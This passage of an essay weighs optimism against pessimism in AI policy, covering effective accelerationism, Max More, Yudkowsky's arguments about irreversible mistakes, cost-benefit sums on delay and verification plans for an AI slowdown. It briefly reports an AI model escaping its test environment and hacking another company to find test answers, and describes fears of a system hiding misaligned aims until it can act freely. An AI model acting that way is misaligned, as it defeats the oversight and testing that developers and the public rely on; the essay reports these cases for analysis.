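A decision to build or release an AI system that might escape human control is much more like the pilot's decision than the insurance agent's. An insurance agent who misjudges a customer hears "no" and dials the next number. Met Life stood to lose about $3 million if the special force failed, and it could then have gone back to its old way of hiring. People could not learn from an AI catastrophe this way if it killed them or left them unable to correct the system.

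The studies also measured how individuals did compared with others, so they provide little evidence about what happens when everyone becomes more optimistic. A presidential election has one winner even if all the candidates are pessimistic. Seligman heard that Met Life had increased its share of the personal insurance market by almost 50% after it began hiring for optimism, but other insurers must have lost the share it gained. Optimistic founders of AI companies might likewise win customers and investors from cautious ones without making the technology any safer.

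Seligman advises against optimism when planning for a risky and uncertain future, and this rule fits the decision about AI better than his sales figures do. It does not settle whether companies should build superintelligence. If waiting could lead to deaths, as More argues, and going ahead could too, then being too hopeful about either could be a fatal mistake.

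## How accelerationists made optimism a virtue again

Starting in 2022, effective accelerationists gave people building AI the opposite of Seligman's advice. They argued that pessimism was dangerous because a society that expects the worst stops building and declines.

### From quick notes to a manifesto

Verdon and his fellow founders set out their ideas in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They started from a theory in physics that matter tends towards forms that capture more energy and give off more heat. They regarded life, intelligence and capitalism as results of that tendency, and wanted to speed it up. They based their confidence on competition between companies, ideas and ways of organising society, and wrote little about mood.

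Mood became central to e/acc in March 2023, when Verdon and his anonymous co-founder, Bayeslord, talked on Twitter with Marc Andreessen, who helped write the first widely used web browser and co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to a transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon called e/acc a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity", meaning a set of ideas that would spread from person to person and displace despair. He said that talented friends had become depressed about the future, partly from reading too much LessWrong. Bayeslord said the founders had kept their principles short because they were too busy to write long rebuttals. This left followers with less to test, but he said the founders had found that it also gave critics less to attack.

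That October, Andreessen (2023) set out the mood as a creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which repeats the words "We believe" 113 times (Jones, 2023). He lists both e/acc founders among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism and ends by telling readers they have a duty to be optimistic. In December, Fridman introduced Verdon on the Lex Fridman Podcast by quoting his description of e/acc as an "optimism virus", a milder version of the weapon Verdon had described in March.

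These writers forecast that growth and intelligence will prevail, urge people to stop being gloomy, and trust markets to correct mistakes. A reader can accept any one of these without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

### The forecast that growth will prevail

Verdon told Fridman that the future would statistically be "better and grander". Andreessen reached a similar forecast from economic history. He argued that technology makes goods cheaper, buyers spend the savings on other things, and companies hire people to supply those things. He wrote that this cycle had run for hundreds of years and that by 2019 it had produced more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. He also listed problems that inventions had solved, such as darkness, solved by electric lighting, and pandemics, solved by vaccines. He concluded that more technology can solve any material problem.

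Jones objected that the upward spiral leaves out market crashes. Andreessen could answer that economies recovered from past crashes and that people are now far richer than before. This is a good answer about crashes, but it does not extend to a disaster that nobody survives. Clifford's shipowner also had a long record of safe voyages. People can only look back on setbacks they survived, so that record is weak evidence about the chance of one they would not survive.

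Another problem is that the founders did not predict that things would go well for people. They expected intelligence to leave biological bodies behind to spread through space. A universe full of thriving machines with no humans would fulfil their prediction, so someone could accept it completely and still have a p(doom) of 90%. Andreessen, by contrast, wrote that the machinery of technology and markets "works for us".

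A reader of the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* attacked the founders' wish to follow the "will of the universe" by imagining a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because nature intends her body to return its nutrients to the soil. Most people would look for another doctor. Even if nature favours an outcome, that is no reason to want it.

Verdon answered a similar objection in 2026 on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. Hsu asked what he would say to somebody who accepts the trend but does not want humans to disappear, however impressive their successors. Verdon said he understood this preference and that evolution had given it to people. But he wanted a morality that does not depend on what a mind is made of, and proposed judging a civilisation by how much energy it captures and how long it lasts. He preferred this to judging by happiness because, he said,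 suffering is not an objective quantity in physics.

This reply confuses what people can measure with what they have reason to value. For example, a parent can want her children to outlive her without being mistaken about physics. Verdon also replied, more appealingly, that people and machines could live in partnership and that AI might greatly lengthen human life. But a general tendency towards more intelligence doesn't support that forecast about how humans will fare.

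### The campaign against gloom

Andreessen and Verdon thought pessimism was damaging because people who expect technology to cause harm build less of it, which slows economic growth. Once growth stops, they believed, people can gain only at one another's expense, and politics becomes a fight over how to divide existing wealth. Andreessen told the March 2023 gathering that this had been happening since the 1970s.

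He also suggested why people become gloomy so easily. Early humans lived in constant danger, and he thought evolution had left the brain with a fear circuit and a taste for exploration but "no optimism circuit". Curiosity leads people to think only that the unknown might be good. If he were right, people would have to work at being optimistic. But the planning fallacy suggests that most people are naturally optimistic, at least about their own plans.

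In the manifesto, Andreessen blamed a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" carried out under names including "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics". In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, an interview by the writer James Pethokoukis, he said that founders already find it hard to make something new, and find it harder when people call them evil for trying. When Pethokoukis asked whether America was already techno-optimist, Andreessen largely agreed. He said that ordinary people love their phones and trust technology companies more than most institutions, and that his real target was the elite who make policy and can stop a project.

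That is a much narrower claim than that a civilisation has lost hope. It also points to regulation more than mood, as does Andreessen's own evidence. He told Pethokoukis that, within the same supposedly demoralised country, productivity had leapt ahead in software and electronics, where people were free to innovate, and stagnated in healthcare, education and housing. He partly explained this by saying that nobody felt as threatened by a microchip as by a dam or a reactor. But if rules account for most of the difference, critics and defenders should examine them one at a time, and telling people to cheer up is no substitute for that.

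The investor Lonsdale made a cultural version of the argument in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. He noted that inspiring science fiction came before the space and digital ages, and that the public soured on technology as the stories turned dark. This timing is weak evidence that the stories changed public attitudes, because novelists also respond to the mood around them. Accidents, wars and pollution could have made both the stories and the public more pessimistic.

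Verdon's main argument was that expecting doom makes it more likely. In 2026 he added a more specific mechanism, telling Manifold that people obsessed with dangerous viruses end up studying ones close to the worst, and one may then leak from a laboratory. Similarly, he blamed an AI company for its dispute with the US government over Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos, because the company had trained a model for cyberattacks.

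Fear can lead people to build what they fear, which is a good reason for safety researchers to be careful about what they create. But Verdon also said that AI doom would become much less likely if worriers stopped thinking about it. A model that writes excellent software will usually be good at finding flaws in software too, whether or not its makers think about attackers. Makers who don't are less likely to find out what the model can do before somebody misuses it.

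Some critics thought the campaign would undermine its own goals. Fortune quoted the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who warned that treating much of society with "withering contempt" would turn people against the politics of growth. The New Atlantis reported that the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders in 2023 that they were frightening people and prompting non-profits to press for regulation.

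E/acc can be defended as a message mainly for engineers rather than the public. Nadia Asparouhova, who wrote the New Atlantis essay, traced its appeal to engineers who felt ashamed of their industry after years of criticism. Verdon wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes". Asparouhova argued that the founders wanted more people to take part in technology and make concrete plans for it, including for its risks. This is a reasonable aim, and encouragement may well help a discouraged engineer persist.

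It does not justify what accelerationists say about their opponents. Andreessen promised to explain to worried people that "their fears are unwarranted", and attributed those fears to resentment and rage. Verdon joked that he asks such people whether they have an anxiety disorder. Even a correct explanation of why a person worries would not show whether the danger exists. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) also accused Andreessen of attacking straw men.

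When Pethokoukis raised the charge of utopianism, Andreessen replied that he hoped for a better world, not a perfect one. He said that people, including technologists, are deeply flawed, and so are the technologies they build. This answers the charge but weakens the manifesto. If flawed people are building powerful, flawed machines, some fears about those machines are warranted, and the useful work is to find out which.

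### Trust in trial and error

The accelerationists' best argument is about how societies correct their mistakes. In the 2022 notes, the founders argued that officials who try to steer a whole society rely on a simple model of it and on incomplete information, which becomes less accurate as it passes up the hierarchy. If the people at the top become corrupt, nobody below them can easily put things right. The founders argued that competition works better because many people try different things, and money and talent move towards what succeeds. Andreessen drew the same lesson from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among the people in it.

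Verdon gave the pandemic as an example in March 2023. He said China bet early on a single policy of shutting everything down, while American states tried different policies and found a good compromise sooner. He offered no figures. The United States recorded far more deaths per person than China in the first two years, so the comparison depends on how one weighs lives against lost business and freedom. The example still illustrates his point that people learn more from 50 experiments than from one.

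He admitted that greater variety brings "more potential for downside" as well as upside. Suppose 50 developers each try their own approach to AI, and each has a 10% chance of a great discovery and a 1% chance of a mistake from which nobody recovers. If their results are independent, the chance of at least one discovery is

1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5%,

and the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%.

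With a single developer, the figures would be 10% and 1%. In most industries this is an excellent trade, because a failed product ruins only its maker and everyone else copies the successful ones. But trial and error doesn't work when a failure could leave no one to learn from it.

Bayeslord replied with an argument he called "alpha dissipation". If a few companies keep the most powerful models to themselves, everybody else stays weak, and anyone who builds or steals such a model gains an enormous advantage. If the models spread as they improve, people everywhere can strengthen their defences. Verdon took the same view in 2026, when he told Manifold that the greatest danger was one company or country getting far ahead of the rest. He favoured open-source AI, which anyone can copy and modify, as an imperfect way to prevent this.

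This changes the calculation, which assumed that one developer's mistake would harm everyone and that the other 49 could not stop it. If they could contain it, the 39.5% risk would fall, perhaps by a lot. That depends on whether defence is easier than attack. Companies can use AI to repair their software as fast as others use it to find flaws. A newly designed virus would be harder to contain, because it could spread around the world before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine. General confidence in markets is not enough to determine which case a rogue AI would resemble.

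Andreessen replied that caution also causes deaths, though they are harder to see. He blamed the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe, for the failure to build nuclear power plants across America. He told Pethokoukis that, because they lack modern energy, millions of people die each year from the smoke of wood and other fuels burned at home. He considered deaths from delayed medical advances just as serious as shootings, and in the manifesto he called letting people die for lack of AI "a form of murder".

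Andreessen is right that a regulator should count the people a ban would harm. But he counted only the deaths a delay would cause, not the lives it might save. Whether a delay is worth those deaths depends, as it did for Bostrom, on how much it lowers the risk of extinction. Andreessen didn't estimate this reduction, and his conclusion follows only if it is close to zero, which people who fear AI dispute.

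### Max More's rejection of faith

The founders wrote that e/acc is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". But Max More had written in 1998 that "practical optimism and passive faith are incompatible". An adaptation process that runs through the whole universe looks much like the outside forces More warned people not to rely on.

Accelerationists do act, though. The founders go on to say in the same sentence that they aim to speed the process up. Verdon left his job, sold his car, moved in with his parents and spent $100,000 on computer chips to start a company. Another supporter, quoted anonymously in The New Atlantis, urged readers to build a family, a start-up or a spaceship and do something hard, after which "existence will take care of the rest."

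The founders did the same with at least one specific danger. Some people fear that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, leaving a universe full of intelligence with nobody to experience it. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* tell readers not to worry, because conscious machines would outcompete such "zombie" intelligence. The founders gave no evidence that consciousness gives machines this advantage and did not say what would change their minds. This comes close to failing More's test for faith, which was whether a believer would examine contrary evidence.

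Verdon moved further towards passive optimism in 2026, when he said on Manifold that progress was inevitable. He expected some people to merge with machines and some machines to live entirely apart from humans, and he was "at peace with all these paths". He thought people could still avoid needless suffering on the way, so effort could still achieve something. But he had also told Fridman that pessimism makes a bad future more likely, and if pessimism can cause decline, progress is not inevitable.

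Andreessen's manifesto has the same tension. He wrote that the spiral of markets and innovation never ends, then closed with a passage, credited to David Deutsch, about people's duty to be optimistic because the future is "open, not predetermined". The passage closely follows one by Karl Popper that Deutsch quotes in *The Beginning of Infinity*. Popper's duty was to fight for a better world, which makes sense only if people might lose, so his view is much closer to More's than to Andreessen's endless spiral.

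On central planning, More and the accelerationists hardly differ:

| Subject | More, 1998 | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, 2022 | Andreessen, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control by experts | No group can understand or control an economy | Accurate control is practically impossible | The centre knows nothing |
| How to improve society | Try many solutions at once, and change institutions piece by piece | Keep variety high and let competition choose | Let markets discover what works |
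| Powerful new technologies | Develop them carefully, without stifling progress | Let the free market find their uses | Speed them up, because delay costs lives |
| Confidence in the future | Comes from people's own efforts | Comes from a process that people can accelerate | Comes from technology and markets |

Trust in decentralised trial and error was an Extropian principle long before e/acc adopted it. More's reading list and Andreessen's list of patron saints share five authors: Hayek, David Friedman, Kevin Kelly, Matt Ridley and Julian Simon. The resemblance is even stronger in the 1995 version of the Principles, where More attacked environmentalists for "irresponsible doomsday predictions". He dropped that passage in 1998 and described Extropians as "radical in intent but cautious in approach", reasoning that changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. He also wrote that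 they did not pursue technology for its own sake. Andreessen, by contrast, listed "risk management" among the names for the demoralisation campaign.

Giulio Prisco's reaction shows how easily an Extropian could overlook these differences. In December 2023 he wrote in Turing Church that he had looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and had found none so far. The movement discussed the subjects he remembered from the Extropians' mailing list, and he liked its libertarian politics. His favourite line from Verdon was a profane demand for defiant optimism. He also agreed that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, although he doubted that today's physics could explain life and consciousness.

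Prisco knew the earlier movement from the inside, so he is a good source on the shared mood and interests, but he is a weaker source on shared principles because he also calls himself a cosmist and wants people to become engineers of the cosmos. That may have made the idea of a will of the universe more attractive to him than to someone who took More's warnings about outside forces seriously.

In 2014 the investor Peter Thiel distinguished definite optimists, who have a plan for a better future and work on it, from indefinite optimists, who expect the future to be better without knowing how. An e/acc founder is a definite optimist about her product but usually an indefinite one about what all the products together will do to the world. Asparouhova, although sympathetic, conceded that e/acc may not offer the road map that definite optimists need.

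### Optimism in industry and government

The appeal to optimism reached the White House in February 2025, when the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety. He allowed that safety still mattered but wanted governments to concentrate on the opportunity. This is More's selective focus applied to national policy, where the stakes are much higher because a government that dwells on good news may neglect to test systems that affect everyone.

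Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that talk of doom discourages the investment that would make AI safer. He profits when people invest in AI, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. Money does pay for more reliable systems, and frightened investors might withhold it. But spending on AI, much of it on Nvidia's chips, grew greatly when the warnings were most prominent, so the warnings can't have deterred much investment. Most of the money also went into making AI more capable. Huang's argument would be stronger if he could show that the warnings reduced spending on safety in particular, because they also persuade many donors to fund safety work and many researchers to do it.

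Others questioned the motives of those giving the warnings. Verdon told Fridman in 2023 that fear of AI was useful to large companies seeking regulatory capture, which means getting rules written in their favour. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing this strategy through fear-mongering. In January 2026 Andreessen's firm reissued a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto, and still presented it as a challenge to the prevailing pessimism.

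Accelerationists had allies in government but did not get everything they wanted. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argued that their support for Donald Trump had badly damaged their cause. Then in September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. When Amodei followed with a detailed plan in November, Sacks again called it regulatory capture, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

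The charge is plausible for some rules, such as expensive testing requirements, which a rich company can afford more easily than a start-up. It is less plausible for a rule that makes only the most advanced developers wait, since that would tend to shrink their lead. Musk is also hard to describe as simply a fearful incumbent. In March 2023 Verdon praised him as someone who wanted to "accelerate to the stars", and in the same month Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause. Legislators can check whether a proposal favours large companies by estimating what it would cost each kind of developer, but they would need separate evidence about how dangerous the technology is.

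## The safety writers' case that optimism is not a plan

People who work on AI safety seldom object to cheerfulness as such. They object when companies and governments rely on it in deciding how to build a technology that might kill everyone. "Optimism is not a plan" is a summary of their reply, not a quotation from its leading advocates. The argument runs:

1. AI will turn out well only if people solve particular problems, such as giving very capable systems aims that we can live with.
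2. An attitude does not tell anyone which steps would solve those problems, or when to stop if the steps aren't working.
3. Some failures would leave nobody able to correct them.
4. People should therefore base their confidence on steps they can check.

Someone can accept all of this and still expect AI to turn out well, provided they can say what would make it do so.

### The problems that need solving

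Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that they are gloomy by temperament. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they say they are keener than most people on nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and less worried than most about nuclear war. They treat superintelligence as a special case because it could think for itself, look for ways to escape and build still more powerful technology.

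Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that readers should weigh the hopeful stories against the frightening ones and settle somewhere in the middle. Suppose someone predicts that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. A writer could invent many stories about how this happened, but the outcome is so specific that nobody should expect it unless something powerful is working towards it. They think a superintelligence that is good for humans is a similarly specific outcome, which current training methods are unlikely to produce.

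The whale example shows why a pleasant story is not evidence, but it doesn't show that people will fail to build the AI they want. Thousands of people are trying to produce AI that does what its users want, while nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales. The safety writers' case therefore depends on how well training steers a system, which Soares disputed with Belrose and Pope.

Yudkowsky and Soares call themselves realists, a label that More complained both optimists and pessimists claim. The label adds nothing to their argument, and they themselves say that readers should judge the arguments and ignore the bias of whoever makes them.

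Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) lists his reasons for expecting failure. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink* (2024), points out that most of them concern either whether people can align a superintelligence or whether they can agree not to build one that might wipe them out. Someone who despairs of achieving one has more reason to work on the other.

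Being "optimistic about AI" is too vague to guide anyone, because a person can be optimistic about one part of the problem and pessimistic about another. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner was hopeful about alignment but thought China would never hold back unless the United States was clearly ahead, so he wanted the United States to race. Häggström considers this combination very dangerous, and thinks pessimism about an agreement to hold back is much more likely to be self-fulfilling than pessimism about alignment.

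Even for alignment alone, the right method depends on how hard the problem is. In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of difficulty that ran from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, an open problem in computer science, in between. If alignment is like the steam engine, engineers can build something, watch it break and improve it. If it is as hard as P versus NP, an AI that looked safe in the laboratory might still cause serious harm after its release. Whether a company is optimistic or pessimistic, it needs evidence about where on the scale the problem lies.

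Yudkowsky's view of what such evidence should look like comes partly from computer security. In a 2017 dialogue on the "security mindset", he argued that designers can't make a system secure just by blocking every attack they think of. He said they need a short argument for why the system is safe, with as few assumptions as possible, so that others can examine each one.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

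Yudkowsky's fullest case for caution about irreversible mistakes is *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), which draws on the history of engineering and war. One of its examples is the Viking 1 lander. NASA's engineers knew that nobody could repair it by hand on Mars, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one to fix the mistake.

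NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapour had probably leaked into its pipes during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test a probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness there.

Yudkowsky thinks researchers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and will have to rely on what they learned once AI is strong enough to do so. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, since a clever thief would repay the ten and wait for the larger sum.

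The number of attempts makes a great difference. Suppose each new design has a 30% chance of working, and engineers can keep trying. Even if they learn nothing from their failures, the chance that at least one of ten independent designs works is

1 − 0.7^10 = 97%.

If the first failure is fatal, the chance is 30%.

Critics accept that some mistakes would be final but expect people to learn a great deal before they could make one. In the discussion of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a reader quoted Paul Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky slides between two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn about it from earlier experiments. Yudkowsky denies ever making the second claim. Another reader thought that the real disagreement was about how much of what researchers learn from weaker AI will still hold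 for stronger AI, and that the essay could not settle this.

That reader was right. Yudkowsky's examples show that careful people can fail after passing their own tests, but not how often, because he picked failures. Viking 1 had landed safely and worked for six years before the faulty update.

Recent events give some support to both sides. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. People found out and could respond, as Christiano would expect. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he fears a different kind of failure, in which a system that understands its situation notices that its aims differ from its makers' and hides this until it no longer needs to.

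The possibility of a final mistake also explains how von Wendt distinguished useful optimism from dangerous optimism. He would encourage a researcher to be optimistic about an unlikely approach to alignment, since she risks only her time. He would not encourage a person to eat an unknown mushroom, or a society to race towards superintelligence. This is close to Seligman's rule, which also depends on how bad failure would be. But von Wendt assumed that racing would mostly bring money to people who are already rich, and that safer methods could provide most of the other benefits. If faster AI would cure diseases years earlier, that benefit should also be weighed against the risk.

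### When waiting is worth the cost

A simple calculation can include both the danger and the benefits. Suppose success with AI is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a company or country goes ahead now. Waiting costs 5 but halves the risk. These numbers are illustrative. The expected values are

going ahead = 100(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r* = 100 − 1,100*r*

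waiting = 100 − 1,100(*r*/2) − 5 = 95 − 550*r*.

Waiting is better when 550*r* is greater than 5, which means when the risk is above about 0.9%.

At the median superforecaster's risk estimate of 0.38% from the 2022 tournament, going ahead would be worth 95.8 and waiting 92.9. At the median AI expert's estimate of 3%, going ahead would be worth 67 and waiting 78.5. The two forecasters would therefore make opposite choices even if they were equally cheerful and worked equally hard.

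The threshold also depends on what waiting costs and how much it helps. In general,

threshold = cost of waiting ÷ (1,100 × share of the risk that waiting removes).

| Cost of waiting | Wait if waiting halves the risk and the risk is above | Wait if waiting removes a tenth of the risk and the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 18% |
| 50 | 9.1% | 45% |

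Accelerationists are right not to wait if waiting loses a lot or reduces the risk very little. If the loss is 20, even someone who accepts the 3% estimate should go ahead. If waiting removes none of the risk, perhaps because nobody uses the time for safety research or because a less careful rival builds the system first, then waiting isn't worth any loss.

Häggström asks whether too much optimism is worse than too much pessimism, and the answer depends on the same numbers. Suppose waiting brings a loss of 5 but halves the risk. A government that mistakes a 5% risk for 0.5% goes ahead and loses 22.5 compared with waiting. One that mistakes a 0.2% risk for 5% waits and loses 3.9 compared with going ahead. But if waiting brings a loss of 50, a government that waits because it mistakes a 0.2% risk for 10% loses 48.9 compared with going ahead.

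People can also use the calculation to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 10%, and each delay halves it but loses 5 units of value. Four delays bring the risk down to about 0.6%, and a fifth would lose more value than it saved. Someone who insisted on zero risk would never go ahead, because repeated halving never reaches zero.

### Replies from the optimists

More could reply that these objections don't apply to dynamic optimism, which requires action and which he never offered as a substitute for a plan. That defends his principle well but helps little in deciding whether to wait. Someone who takes his advice to act could build AI faster or build equipment for inspecting data centres, and they can't use his effort rule to choose between these without estimating how feasible each is.

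More's twelve characteristics of optimists include doubting any supposed limit that nobody has convincingly demonstrated. This advice works for a runner or an inventor, who can test a limit and recover from failing. It could do harm with superintelligence, because the only conclusive way to demonstrate that a limit is real might be to cross it and cause the catastrophe.

Another reply is that delay leads to deaths that could have been prevented. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that the losses from even a decade's delay are "incredibly high", in an essay that the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) discusses in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. Nielsen shares Buterin's unease about slowing technology down, but adds that giving up a technology is sometimes progress, as with asbestos and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Lives lost to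 delay count against waiting, so people who expect AI to end ageing should give those losses a lot of weight and compare them with their estimate of the risk.

Optimists can also reply that pessimism is not a plan either, since even a p(doom) of 95% doesn't determine which law a legislator should pass. Some pessimists agree that a plan is missing. In *Open letter to doomers*, a writer who wants to stop general AI complains of never having seen a meaningful plan for convincing enough people to stop it.

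But other pessimists have named steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation used to train an AI system, track AI chips and ban research towards superintelligence. People would keep the AI they already have. Inspectors could tell that the plan was failing if they found undeclared chips or a training run above the limit. However, a draft agreement doesn't give governments a reason to sign it, so part of the letter's complaint still stands.

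Pessimists should also have to say what would prove them wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares don't. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in the answer. But their criticism has some merit, because if no safe experiment can reproduce the dangerous conditions, good behaviour in today's models will never reassure Yudkowsky.

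His position is at least partly testable, though. He compares AI research to alchemy because researchers have recipes that work but can't say in advance which new ones will, or why. If they could correctly predict a new model's behavior in unfamiliar situations by examining its inner workings, the comparison would be much weaker.

### "Death with Dignity"

Safety writers sometimes choose an attitude too. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the 2025 book. The announcement's title was an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky was serious in forecasting that humanity would obviously not solve alignment. He wrote that when survival is so unlikely, even doubling the chance seems only to take it from 0% to 0%, and people find it hard to keep working.

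He therefore suggested that they aim to help humanity die with more dignity, and that they measure dignity by the log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, this is

log₂(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one unit, and so does raising it from 33% to 50%, although the second gain in probability is about 170 times as large.

Log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so the action that gives humanity the best chance of survival also gives it the highest log odds. Using log odds changes only how progress looks to the person making it. Yudkowsky chose a frame that would keep people working without changing their estimate, which is what More meant by a commitment. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains the idea this way, describing people who see no good option and so give up on research, lie in bed depressed or spend their salaries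 on short-term pleasures, when they could be doing whatever has the best chance of helping.

Critics who shared his forecast disliked the mood. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but describes talk of dying as demotivating. "Playing to your outs" is a card player's phrase for working out which cards could still win the game and playing as though they will come. This is very close to the hope that Pettit described.

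Yudkowsky had warned in the original post that people who assume a lucky break in order to keep going tend to assume several. People can safely plan around a lucky break if they keep count of how many they are assuming. Suppose a researcher's plan needs three independent lucky breaks, each with a 20% chance. The plan has at most a 0.8% chance of success. A plan that needs only one break with a 5% chance is better, although 5% sounds worse than 20%.

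Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought humanity had a worthwhile chance of avoiding an AI takeover even in a "minimal-dignity" future, in which the groups working on such risks gained almost no more people or influence. That is a forecast rather than a plan, but Karnofsky also named mechanisms that might work. In his Cold Takes post *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he discussed using AI systems as checks on one another. He also described the difficulties, for example that learning about dangerous AI from today's systems may be like learning medicine only from mice. Because he gave both the mechanisms and the difficulties, other people can examine his optimism, which they couldn't do if it were only a mood.

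Häggström at first thought Yudkowsky should have shown more humility, because researchers who admired him might be discouraged. He changed his mind after considering Olah's scale of alignment difficulty. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, others need to hear that from him to choose the right methods, and if he kept quiet to reassure them, a developer could release something dangerous. Häggström still finds Yudkowsky overconfident, but asks only that he report his honest judgement.

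### Doom as a group identity

Nielsen observes that visions of the future with catchy labels tend to attract tribes, and that "tribe is often the enemy of good thought." Pessimists have this problem as well as optimists, because a person whose friends and reputation depend on expecting doom has something to lose by accepting good news.

Yudkowsky has made this worse by how he describes his opponents. In his 2026 essay he calls people who deny that humanity gets only one try "disaster monkeys" and says they misunderstand him because they are motivated to. Yet one reader who looked at the statements he was answering found them reasonable. Andreessen made the same mistake when he attributed his critics' fears to resentment.

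Other evidence suggests that safety writers are not simply attached to gloom. Häggström notes that in early 2023, when people suddenly began to take AI risk much more seriously, Yudkowsky became somewhat more hopeful about an agreement. *Have we already lost?* (2026) answers no and gives reasons for optimism, even though its writer had become more pessimistic about the safety community's earlier plans.

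### Nielsen's wise optimist and Buterin's defensive acceleration

Several writers have tried to tie hope to specific actions. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes a personal crisis that began when he came to doubt that his work on AI was wise. He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book about neural networks offline, but decided that he first needed to understand the wider problem.

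Nielsen fears that scientists will discover "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap, simple instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Superintelligence could speed up their discovery. Aligning it would not be enough, because a doomsday cult could also use an obedient system. Nielsen therefore thinks that how much power a system gives people matters more than whether a human controls it.

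His remedy is to supply enough safety to keep up with that power. He considers safety a public good, which benefits everyone but which markets undersupply, and cites a price on carbon as an example of how governments can change what markets reward. Supplying more safety alongside progress would stop working, he says, if scientists found a recipe so hard to defend against that the only protection was to suppress the research leading to it.

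Buterin's defensive acceleration, or d/acc, has a clearer programme. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, and he distrusts plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme power. His model is Switzerland, which is hard to invade but easy to trade with. He grants that AI differs from other technologies and might cause human extinction, so he doesn't call for accelerating everything.

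People could check whether d/acc is working in each field. In computing, they could compare how long companies take to repair a flaw with how long attackers take to exploit it. In biology, they could compare how long it takes to design and distribute a vaccine with how long a new virus takes to spread. If defenders kept falling further behind in either field, the plan would be failing there.

The main difficulty is that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can fully separate them, as the mathematician John von Neumann wrote in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes. For example, software that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Nielsen adds that Buterin does not say how to change markets so that companies build more defensive technology, though Buterin says that profit-seeking will not produce it automatically.

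### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had predicted catastrophe in *AI 2027*, published a scenario of what it thinks should happen instead. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" and the least bad plan the group knows of. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, so that superintelligence arrives in about 2040 instead of 2030. They make AI research public and let other companies and countries catch up. They also arrange that, if the deal collapses, the data centres built since it was made will be destroyed, so that nobody can race even faster than before.

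Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* how the two governments could check on each other. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to licensed data centres. They could find most existing chips from sales records and the enormous power use of the buildings that hold them. The project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5%, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisively dangerous.

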